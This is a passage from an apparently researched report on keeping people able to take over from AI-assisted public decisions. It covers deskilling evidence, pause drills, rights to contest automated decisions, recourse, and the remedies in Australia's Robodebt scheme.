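As people delegate more, they approach what Margondai and colleagues call the *surrender threshold*, beyond which a *re-entry barrier* makes it hard to take back control. Past that threshold, they become reluctant to switch the AI off, doubt their own judgment and may be unable to do the task. Under this theory, the loss of skill isn't necessarily permanent. People relearn faster than they first learned, but an emergency doesn't leave them enough time to do so.

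Under the proposed remedy, a *recovery mechanism*, the system stops giving output when the person asks, leaves a period of quiet, and returns the decision to her along with responsibility for it. Responsibility passes to her only if someone has shown that her capacity has returned. Until then, the developers, the institution and whoever authorised the system share it. Without this condition, she would become the moral crumple zone described earlier, taking the blame for a weakness that the system helped cause.

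This seems fair to the official, but Margondai and colleagues leave open what test would show that capacity has returned. In the meantime, the claimant at the benefits agency also needs somebody to answer for a mistake, and "shared" responsibility could easily mean that nobody answers for it. The agency is the obvious candidate, since it decides whether to test its officials. The rule also shouldn't limit who can stop the model. Stopping a suspension takes little skill, because the agency just keeps paying the claimant, but deciding afterwards whether she is entitled may take a lot.

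Margondai and colleagues ran no experiment and present the threshold as a testable prediction. If their theory is right, people's unaided performance should hold up for a while as they delegate more, then drop sharply. A steady, straight-line decline over the whole range would refute the threshold and fit simple skill decay instead. Researchers could check this by following matched groups, one with AI and one without, and regularly testing both without it.

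The test has to follow individuals, because averages can hide sudden drops. Suppose ten officials each fall suddenly from 80% accuracy to 50%, one official a month. The team's average then declines by 3 points a month, which looks like steady decay. A yearly test would give the agency plenty of warning of steady decay, but if skill drops suddenly at a threshold, an official who did well in January might be unable to do the job by June.

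### Do professionals lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021, with it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In about three months after it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the system off.

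That is a large drop, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients off their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't tell whether busier doctors hurried. The drop was biggest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance.

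Two other results in the same study also count against the idea that the doctors simply lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes among its objections. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier rate without it. That gap could be chance, but it could also mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

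van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials.

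A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a less exact measure than counting those with adenomas.

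| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

This doesn't refute the Polish study. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The designs also differ, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI has gone. If so, the benefits agency's officials might do worst during a short pause, or when they handle one paused region while the model advises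 them on all the others, and they might do better after some weeks without it.

Other field evidence is also reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors. In examinations without AI, the doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors could improve over three years through experience alone, which could hide some loss of skill.

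In experiments with members of the public, using AI hurt people's unaided performance within a single session. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for people who never had it. They also skipped more problems. This looks more like the loss of attention in Margondai and colleagues' theory than the slow loss of a professional skill.

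People in aviation have worried about this problem for longer. In 2009 the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, and the plane stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which listed the lack of any training in manual flying at high altitude as one of the contributing causes. So the pilots may never have learned this skill, like the accountant who had always had the program. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now advises pilots to practise manual flying regularly, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports similar guidance from the US aviation regulator. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't establish how much practice is enough.

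The evidence that experienced professionals lose their skills through AI is weak and mixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say in their reply that evidence about less experienced doctors is also scarce. Still, someone who has only ever worked with the model may never have learned to do the work without it, and an agency that has used its model for ten years will have many such officials. The agency would be prudent to train new staff to do the work without the model, as well as giving experienced staff practice.

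### Keeping people able to take over

The benefits agency can't judge its officials' unaided skill from their results with the model. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. Those who had used the help did worse alone than their earlier scores suggested, while those who hadn't did slightly better. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work with the AI off.

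*Unaided practice* is cheap. If the agency's two officials each work one day a month without the model, they finish 15 files instead of 30. Reviewing the other 15 at €20 each costs €300. Software that tells people how much they rely on the AI may reduce the need for these days. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received this feedback did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had AI, but no better.

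*Spare staff* cost much more. Deciding 600 cases a month without the model takes 400 hours, and the two officials have 200 between them. Keeping two more officials only for emergencies would cost €12,000 a month at the same rate. The agency would do better to train colleagues in other departments and bring them in for practice days, provided those departments can release them in a crisis.

*Fallback channels* are the phone lines, counters and paper forms that claimants use when the automated route fails. The White House blueprint says that an institution should staff and maintain them for as long as it uses the system, and test them with people who have trouble with the automated route. If a system can cause immediate financial loss, the blueprint says human help should be available at once or, where possible, before the harm occurs. The people who still call after most claimants have stopped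 may be the ones who need the phone line most, even if the institution is tempted to close it to save money.

Contract terms determine whether the agency can afford to switch the model off. If it pays the full fee during a pause, managers have a reason to end the pause too soon. The contract should let the agency pause the model without penalty, keep the model's past outputs in a readable form, and buy the provider's help for some months after the contract ends. The Finnish accountants relied on the old program's records and its maker's advice, and would have been much worse off without them.

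According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI. By the article's interpretation, letting people's judgment decline might itself break the law. That is a bold reading of a ban on obstruction, and an agency would be rash to wait for a court to adopt it before acting to maintain its staff's judgment.

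### A week without the model

The agency can test its plan by pausing the model for a week just after a monthly run, when all 600 new recommendations still need review.

1. On Monday morning the senior manager orders the pause. A tester then tries to suspend a fictional claimant on the model's recommendation, and the payment system should refuse. All 600 real payments continue.
2. The two officials receive 75 files, as many as they can finish in the week at 40 minutes each. Fifty come from the waiting cases and 25 from claimants whom the model didn't flag. The files carry no scores or model-written summaries, so the officials can't tell which are which.
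3. The officials decide each case and note anything they couldn't find or didn't know how to do.
4. A separate team investigates all 75 cases and corrects any mistakes before the agency sends a notice to anyone.
5. The manager compares the letters, calculations and data transfers that went out that week with those of a normal week, to find tasks that the system had been doing unnoticed.

Continuing the payments is the right default, even though it costs slightly more. If the benefit is worth €200 a week, continuing to pay while all 600 cases wait gives €64,000 a week to the 320 people who aren't entitled to it. Suspending the payments would withhold €56,000 a week from the 280 who are. The agency can try to recover overpayments, but repaying people later wouldn't reverse an eviction caused by the suspension.

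In a normal week the officials clear 150 of the waiting cases, so the drill leaves them 100 behind. Catching up takes 33 hours of overtime, which costs €2,000. If the separate team spends an hour on each file, that adds €4,500. About 53 of the 100 delayed claimants aren't entitled, and another week's payments to them come to nearly €11,000. The drill therefore costs around €17,000, most of it in payments that the agency may get back.

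With the model's advice, officials get about 35% of flagged cases wrong, or about 18 of the 50. If they are just as good without the advice, chance could still produce 11 to 24 mistakes (22% to 48%), so 30 mistakes would be a clear warning but 20 would mean little. Four drills a year would narrow that range to 29% to 42%. This is still too rough to catch a sudden decline in one official, because each handles only about 25 flagged files per drill.

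A week-long drill is also too short to reveal a task that the system performs once a year, and the Finnish firm's missing allocation took about a year to surface. The agency needs the provider to list everything the system does, and should check the list against what the drill reveals.

Before the agency resumes using the model, it should run the model again on current data, because the 550 recommendations still waiting are a week old. It should also review how the officials did without the model. If officials make clearly fewer mistakes without the recommendations than with them over several drills, the agency should use the model to choose the files but stop showing officials its recommendations.

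## How an affected person contests a decision

An agency that doubts its model can override, audit or pause it. A person whose payment has stopped may know at once that the agency is wrong, and even why, but she has to get someone there to review the decision.

Suppose the benefit has an income limit of €2,000 a month and the agency's file shows that a woman earns €2,400. She earns only €1,500, but the tax authority has added the €900 wages of someone with the same name to her record. The false record passed the agency's gate, the warning letter went to her old address, and an official approved the suspension.

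### From the letter to the fresh look

She first needs *notice* that the agency has made a decision and that a model played a part in it. For recruitment, the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* says employers should tell candidates how they use a tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards are in place. Some privacy notices the regulator saw were not specific or visible enough. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* adds that employers did not consistently make sure candidates could challenge decisions. For the woman, the most useful accuracy figure would be that 39% of the agency's suspensions are wrong.

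She then needs *reasons* specific enough to dispute. The ICO's draft guidance says that an institution must explain the particular decision, not just repeat its privacy notice. The explanation should include which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. If the woman is told "The tax authority reported wages of €2,400 in March from two employers", she can reply that she has only one, whereas "Our systems have identified a change in your circumstances" contains no specific claim for her to dispute.

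To prove her case, an affected person needs the record entry the institution relied on, with its date and source. She also needs a chance to answer, which under the draft includes supplying information the institution missed.

A reviewer then takes a *fresh look* at the decision. The ICO expects the reviewer to have all the relevant data, consider the person's new evidence and be able to change the decision. But *Article 22C Safeguards for automated decision-making* requires only human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer can be a member of the institution's own staff. Neither the article nor the draft's list of what reviewers should do requires the reviewer to be independent. At the benefits agency, the official who approved the suspension should not handle the appeal. The new officer should also read the woman's payslips before the model's recommendation, since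 people rely less on advice when they form a view first.

Under the draft, the institution has one month to act on a challenge, or up to three if the request is complex or the person makes several. If the benefit is worth €200 a week, the woman loses about €2,600 over three months without it.

Whether she can wait that long depends on whether payment continues in the meantime. Article 22C contains no rule on this, but American constitutional law does. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because people that poor may have nothing to live on while they wait. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. By that reasoning, the woman has a strong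 claim to keep her income-tested benefit until she has had a hearing.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people need accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress to accept an AI system's power over them as rightful. Abiri draws on Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them clearly. This is a good reason to offer appeals, but a courteous procedure could satisfy many people while rarely correcting anything, so an institution should also count the corrections.

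### Three rights to an explanation or a challenge

The woman's legal rights depend on where she lives and how much the official did.

| Right | When it applies | What she can get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result | An independent reviewer, and payment in the meantime |
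| EU GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions covered by Article 22 | An explanation of how the institution used her data to reach the result | The fresh look, which comes from Article 22 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if an official took them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Any right to have the decision reviewed or reversed |

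The EU's Court of Justice explained what the second of these rights involves in its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, her credit score was good. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. Like SCHUFA before it, Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

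The judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot simply withhold everything. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This prevents the company from settling the question in its own favour, but it may also mean a long wait for somebody like CK, who had already been through several authorities and courts over a €10 contract.

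Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an institution must still explain its decision if it adds a human reviewer, because the article covers any decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. So the woman would use Article 86 if somebody really reviewed her case, and otherwise the GDPR.

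BEUC wants institutions to give these explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. It also wants each explanation to include enough information for the person to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to a regulator. That would be useful, but complaining to a regulator about an AI system is separate from appealing against a suspended payment.

It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes practical effect. FPF's timeline shows that the July 2026 amendments kept the Act's general starting date of August 2026. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally existed since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that class systems as high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027. An agency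 that received a request today could argue that its model isn't yet high-risk in law. A claimant whose agency keeps an old, unchanged model might even have to wait until August 2030, when the exemption for such systems ends for public authorities.

American states have started to give people rights to contest decisions made by businesses. Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling behind a significant decision, learn the reason for it and see the data used. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated, though the law does not say that a human must do the re-evaluation. Businesses must follow California's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, and one way to comply is to offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Neither state's rules cover public agencies.

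### Why an explanation does not prove a mistake

Suppose the agency tells the woman that the model would not have recommended suspension if her income had been €1,950. This might help someone who really earned €2,400, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Most technical work on explaining models to the people they affect has concentrated on this kind of advice.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define what a challenger has to show. They begin with the institution's own aims, so that a successful challenge binds it to standards it already accepts. Applied to the agency, and in slightly simpler notation, their definitions are:

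1. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the agency cares about. The agency should suspend the payment if the person is not entitled, and otherwise continue it.
2. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what the person's real details justify. Let *p* be the true probability that someone with those details is not entitled, and *τ* the level of risk at which the agency has chosen to act. The agency should suspend the payment if p > τ.
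3. The *actual decision* depends on *q*, the model's estimate of that probability from the details on file. The agency suspends the payment if q > τ.

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the normatively correct decision, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the epistemically correct one. A decision can be contestable in one sense but not the other. Suppose the threshold τ for flagging a claimant is 50%, and 60% of people with his real details are not entitled. The model was right to flag him, but if he is among the 40% who are entitled, he can contest the suspension on normative grounds, though not on epistemic ones.

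The usual explanations don't establish either kind of error. The statement about €1,950 is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a similar case with a different result. The woman might object that people so alike should get the same decision. Even if she is right, the wrong decision could be the other person's. She may also be mistaken, because rules often have strict cutoffs. A lender may reasonably refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

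Another technique, LIME, estimates whether each detail of an applicant's case pushed the model's output up or down in similar cases. If asking for a bigger loan seems to improve the applicant's chances, something is probably wrong with the model. But the error may affect only a similar case, or be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between LIME's estimate and a person's sound intuition shows only that the model has an error "somewhere" nearby. Nearly every model has errors somewhere, so this is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

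### Evidence that can change the result

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

A person can contest a decision by showing that the model was given a wrong entry. The woman shows that she earns €1,500, and the agency runs the model again with the correct figure. If the model no longer recommends suspension, the agency can reject her challenge only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people see their data and try a limited number of alternative entries themselves.

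**Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers they start from. Suppose the provider trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 70 recommend suspending a claimant while 30 don't. If suspension is the epistemically correct decision, 30 models are wrong about him, and if it isn't, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general:

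chance of error ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This is a good reason to review his case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, since the 70 models may well be right. Unanimity wouldn't prove much either. All 100 models would probably flag the woman, because they would all use the same false wage and the formula assumes the entries are correct.

**Evidence the model did not use.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Even if the software assessed the submitted answers as well as anyone could, this extra evidence changes the conclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, no model is equipped to assess everything a person might present, so someone has to judge that evidence.

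They regard this last kind as usually the closest a challenger can get to a normative case, because the disputed fact often can't be observed. A bank, for example, can't know today whether an applicant will repay a loan in five years. Benefit claimants are in a better position because their entitlement mostly depends on facts that already exist. The woman's payslips could prove that she is under the limit, whatever any model predicts. An agency that responded by discussing its model's accuracy would not be addressing that evidence.

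Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a *triggering standard*, enough evidence to make the institution review the case, from an *overturn standard*, enough to reverse the decision. They consider a decision contestable if the person has information that meets the lower, triggering standard. That seems the right standard for a layperson. Disagreement among models would meet it, and so would the woman's statement that she has only one employer.

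They also show that a counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If an applicant learns "you would have had an interview if you were white", she doesn't need to prove anything about the model's accuracy. But she may not get that statement, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision and the institution could choose a harmless one, such as "you would have had an interview with another year's experience". Advice about what to change also leaves out race, sex and age, the attributes a challenger most needs to test.

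Testing attributes such as race and sex one at a time isn't enough, because a model might favour white men without favouring all white people or all men. With *n* attributes there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to change, even if each attribute has only one alternative. Four attributes therefore need 15 tests, and ten need 1,023.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. An applicant like Behm might ask whether a better test score would have got him an interview. But he would also need to connect the score with his illness and show, perhaps from earlier job reports, that the illness didn't affect his work. Few people would think of all this alone. The number of questions has to be limited,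 because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others.

That account assumes that no official took part. When an official did, the person contesting the decision must also find out how the official used the model's recommendation. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not reveal this.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires companies to tell people which data they used and how different data would have changed the result. The first requirement seems more useful for contesting a decision because it exposes false entries, while the second mostly helps people plan. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to query the model and learn how much the results of equally good models differ, but the ruling doesn't clearly go that far.

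### What appeal figures leave out

In American health insurance, people appeal few refusals, even though most appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private but largely publicly funded, cover older and disabled people and require advance approval for some treatments. In 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF, insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for this approval in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures don't separate refusals that a model recommended from the rest.

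The figures do not show that 82% of all the refusals were wrong, or that the system works because it corrects its mistakes.

At the benefits agency, 196 of the 500 people suspended each month are entitled to their money. Suppose a quarter of them appeal and all win. The agency restores 49 people's payments, and 147 people stay wrongly suspended. If 11 of the 304 people who aren't entitled also appeal and lose, the agency has had 60 appeals, or 12% of its suspensions, and 82% have succeeded. Those are almost exactly the Medicare Advantage figures. Two very different agencies could report them too:

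| | Few mistakes, all appealed | The invented agency | Almost everything wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Successful appeals | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong suspensions | 49 | 196 | 489 |
| Wrongly suspended people who don't appeal | 0 | 147 | 440 |

The share of suspensions that are wrong could be anything from 10% to 98%. People with clear proof are probably more likely to appeal, so those who win would be a poor guide to everyone else. A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision-maker made a mistake, because a doctor may win by sending a document that was missing the first time. Some people who lose may also have been right.

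The ICO advises institutions to monitor these outcomes, since frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. But an absence of reversals may only mean that nobody appealed. To find out whether suspensions were wrong, the agency has to investigate people who didn't appeal. If it picked 50 of the 440 at random, it would find about 17 wrong suspensions on average, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 24. At one hour per file and €60 per hour, this would cost €3,000.

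### Cost, delay, gaming and unequal access

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their proposals would be expensive, since institutions would have to train several models, give people access to them and read the evidence people submit. They reply that the right to contest is empty without this information, and that an institution unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. This argument is persuasive for benefits but weaker for small matters. The woman needs only her record and an officer who will read her payslips, and an institution should provide those before it trains the 100 models.

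*Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) warns that piling up procedures can keep people from getting help in time. If the agency required two internal reviews before an appeal to a tribunal, it would mainly add points at which people might give up. One review with a short deadline would serve them better.

An explanation can enable *gaming* if it reveals how to avoid detection. Someone who could query the model freely might discover what false income to report. Huang and Grote add that people who are already privileged are best placed to exploit such knowledge. But a claimant who corrects a wrong wage in her record isn't gaming the model. The agency can show her that record without revealing the model's thresholds, and it can demand proof of any figure she wants changed.

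People might also appeal just to keep their payments going. If the agency takes four weeks to decide the 60 appeals, continuing the payments gives €8,800 to the 11 people who aren't entitled, while stopping them withholds €39,200 from the 49 who are. In the worst case, all 500 people appeal, and the agency pays €243,200 to people who aren't entitled, some of which it may recover, and €156,800 to people who are. That is the same trade-off as suspending nobody, so continuing the payments is still better if a wrongful suspension is more than about one and a half times as bad as an undeserved payment.

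The most serious objection is that appeals favour people with time, confidence and help. The 147 wrongly suspended people who don't appeal may include those least able to manage without the money, and a fairer procedure doesn't help people who never start it. Case workers would help, but they are expensive. A ten-minute phone call to each of the 500 people would be a cheaper start, at about €5,000 a month. If the calls raised the share of wrongly suspended people who appeal from a quarter to a half, they would restore another 49 payments for roughly €100 each, plus the cost of the appeals.

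The agency could instead have a second officer automatically review every suspension, whether or not the person complains. Reviewing the 440 unchallenged cases would cost €26,400 a month. If the officer found all 147 mistakes, each one found would cost €180. If she found only 30%, as the original reviewers do, each would cost €600, still less than the €1,000 of harm assumed earlier for a wrongful suspension, though she would also overturn some correct suspensions. This is affordable, but if the agency is willing to spend an hour on every case, it should do so before stopping payments.

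Some mistakes are better challenged by a group. Cohen and colleagues argue that individual hearings and appeals work badly for automated decisions, because the results depend on earlier choices about data and training that no single case reveals. When HMRC mistook journeys home through the Republic of Ireland for emigration, each claimant had to prove separately that she still lived in Northern Ireland. One successful challenge to the rule could have settled all their cases.

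Article 110 of the EU's AI Act, which according to the text on EUR-Lex has applied since 27 July 2026, lets consumer organisations enforce the Act against businesses on behalf of a group. This should help borrowers and insurance customers once the duties it would enforce apply. Benefit claimants would have to rely on national courts and tribunals, or on an agency that looks for other mistakes after one is proven. If 40 of the 196 wrongly suspended people had other people's wages on their records and a quarter of those 40 appealed, individual appeals would restore ten payments. An officer who searched for the same fault after the first appeal could restore all 40.

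## Recourse, remedy and repair of the system

When a lender correctly refuses a loan, the applicant has nothing to contest, but she may still want to know what she could change to get a different answer next time. In the technical literature, this kind of advice is called *recourse*. Someone wrongly refused needs a remedy instead, and the institution has to repair whatever caused the mistake.

### The cheapest change that works

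The usual method, as Huang and Grote describe it, is to search for a modified input that changes the model's output while staying as similar to the original as possible. For recourse, the search is normally for the change that costs the person least. Let *x* be her present details, *x′* a possible new set, *f* the model's score and *τ* the pass mark. The problem is then:

minimise cost(x, x′)

subject to f(x′) ≥ τ, where x′ is something she can actually achieve

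Suppose a lender gives 5 points for every €100 of monthly income, takes off 10 points for every €1,000 of debt, and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns €2,000 a month and owes €6,000 scores 100 − 60 = 40, so she needs another 20 points. Let *a* be her extra monthly income in hundreds of euros, and *b* the debt she repays in thousands. If each extra €100 of income costs her 3 units of effort and each €1,000 of repayment costs her 4, the problem becomes:

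minimise 3a + 4b

subject to 5a + 10b ≥ 20, with a ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 6

| Change | Points gained | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €400 more a month | 20 | 12 |
| Repay €2,000 | 20 | 8 |
| Earn €200 more a month and repay €1,000 | 20 | 10 |

The best advice is to repay €2,000. If she has only €1,000 in savings, *b* can't be more than 1, and the combination in the last row becomes the cheapest change.

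The effort figures are the weakest part of the calculation. Earning another €200 a month may be easy for someone whose employer offers overtime but impossible for someone who looks after a sick parent. Lenders rarely know which situation an applicant is in. Huang and Grote note that researchers disagree about whether anyone can sensibly define "similar".

### Why the advice can fail

**The change may be impossible.** People can't choose their age, so developers usually exclude age and similar details from the search. Other changes are possible only for some people. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. This advice is useful only if she can afford to take another internship.

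**An applicant can change an input without changing what it measures.** The loan applicant could pay off her credit card with €2,000 borrowed from her sister. Her recorded debt would fall and her score would reach 60, but she would owe as much as before and be no more likely to repay the new loan. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as changing both the decision and the underlying fact, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. Advice that changes only the score may leave her with a debt she can't afford.

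**The lender may update the model.** Suppose the lender retrains its model while she saves, and the new model gives 4 points for every €100 of income instead of 5. After she repays €2,000, her score is 80 − 40 = 40, the same as when she started.

**The pass mark may change.** If the lender raises it to 65, she will have done everything the lender advised and still be 5 points short. Repaying €3,000 would have protected her against this, but it would have taken 12 units of effort instead of 8 and still wouldn't have been enough under the retrained model. It would be fairer for the lender to bear this risk, for example by promising to honour its advice for six months if nothing else about her changes.

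### Does recourse steer people?

Recourse is advice on how to fit the institution's model, and it assumes that the model was right about the person. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected contestability partly because decision-makers have little incentive to give people evidence to use against them. Recourse places little burden on the institution, since advice about self-improvement gives people no such evidence.

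Huang and Grote discuss philosophers who defend recourse because people need to be able to plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can pursue long-term goals only if they understand how the institutions around them work and what would change an unfavourable decision. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien add that recourse should give people real options, meaning several routes that suit different budgets and timescales. This is a good answer when the decision was correct. Telling the loan applicant about all three routes steers her less than telling her about one, and leaves her better off than telling her nothing.

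Advising a person to change their circumstances does not remedy a wrong decision. If the woman with another person's wages on her record followed the model's explanation and worked fewer hours to bring the recorded total down to €1,950, her real income would fall from €1,500 to €1,050 a month. An institution should therefore ask people to check the facts it used before it advises them to change anything.

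### What a remedy consists of

If this woman wins her appeal after 13 weeks, *reversal* restarts her payments of €200 a week. *Back payment* gives her the €2,600 she missed. *Interest* makes up for the delay, but at 4% a year it comes to only about €13. If she missed her rent, the landlord's late fee could easily be higher. *Compensation* covers losses of that kind, and sometimes distress.

The agency must also *correct the record*, including any copies. It may have told a housing office that she earned too much, or passed a supposed overpayment to a debt collector. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an institution that corrects personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the housing office is not told, she could get her benefit back and then lose her housing support because of the same false wage.

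Governments have had to provide these remedies on a very large scale, and three cases show that this is much harder than correcting one decision.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where it lacked better information, it spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights.

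Averaging yearly income across fortnights fails for anyone whose income varies. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they claimed benefits, when they had earned nothing.

The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated in this way. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

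People inside the system had found the fault years earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government conceded the point in November 2019, in a test case that Deanna Amato brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid.

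ZDNET's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that the first settlement of the class action consisted of A$721 million in refunds, A$398 million in cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. By the end of March 2021, the government had repaid A$723.1 million, about 96% of what it had recovered. The A$112 million in "compensation" was really interest and included the legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) points out that almost a third of the roughly 648,000 people covered by the class action got no payment from the settlement.

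A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, then uncovered new evidence. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) refers to officials' "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" the scheme's unlawfulness. Because of this evidence, the original settlement did not stand, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that A$475 million of this goes to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, more than all the debts the government had unlawfully claimed.

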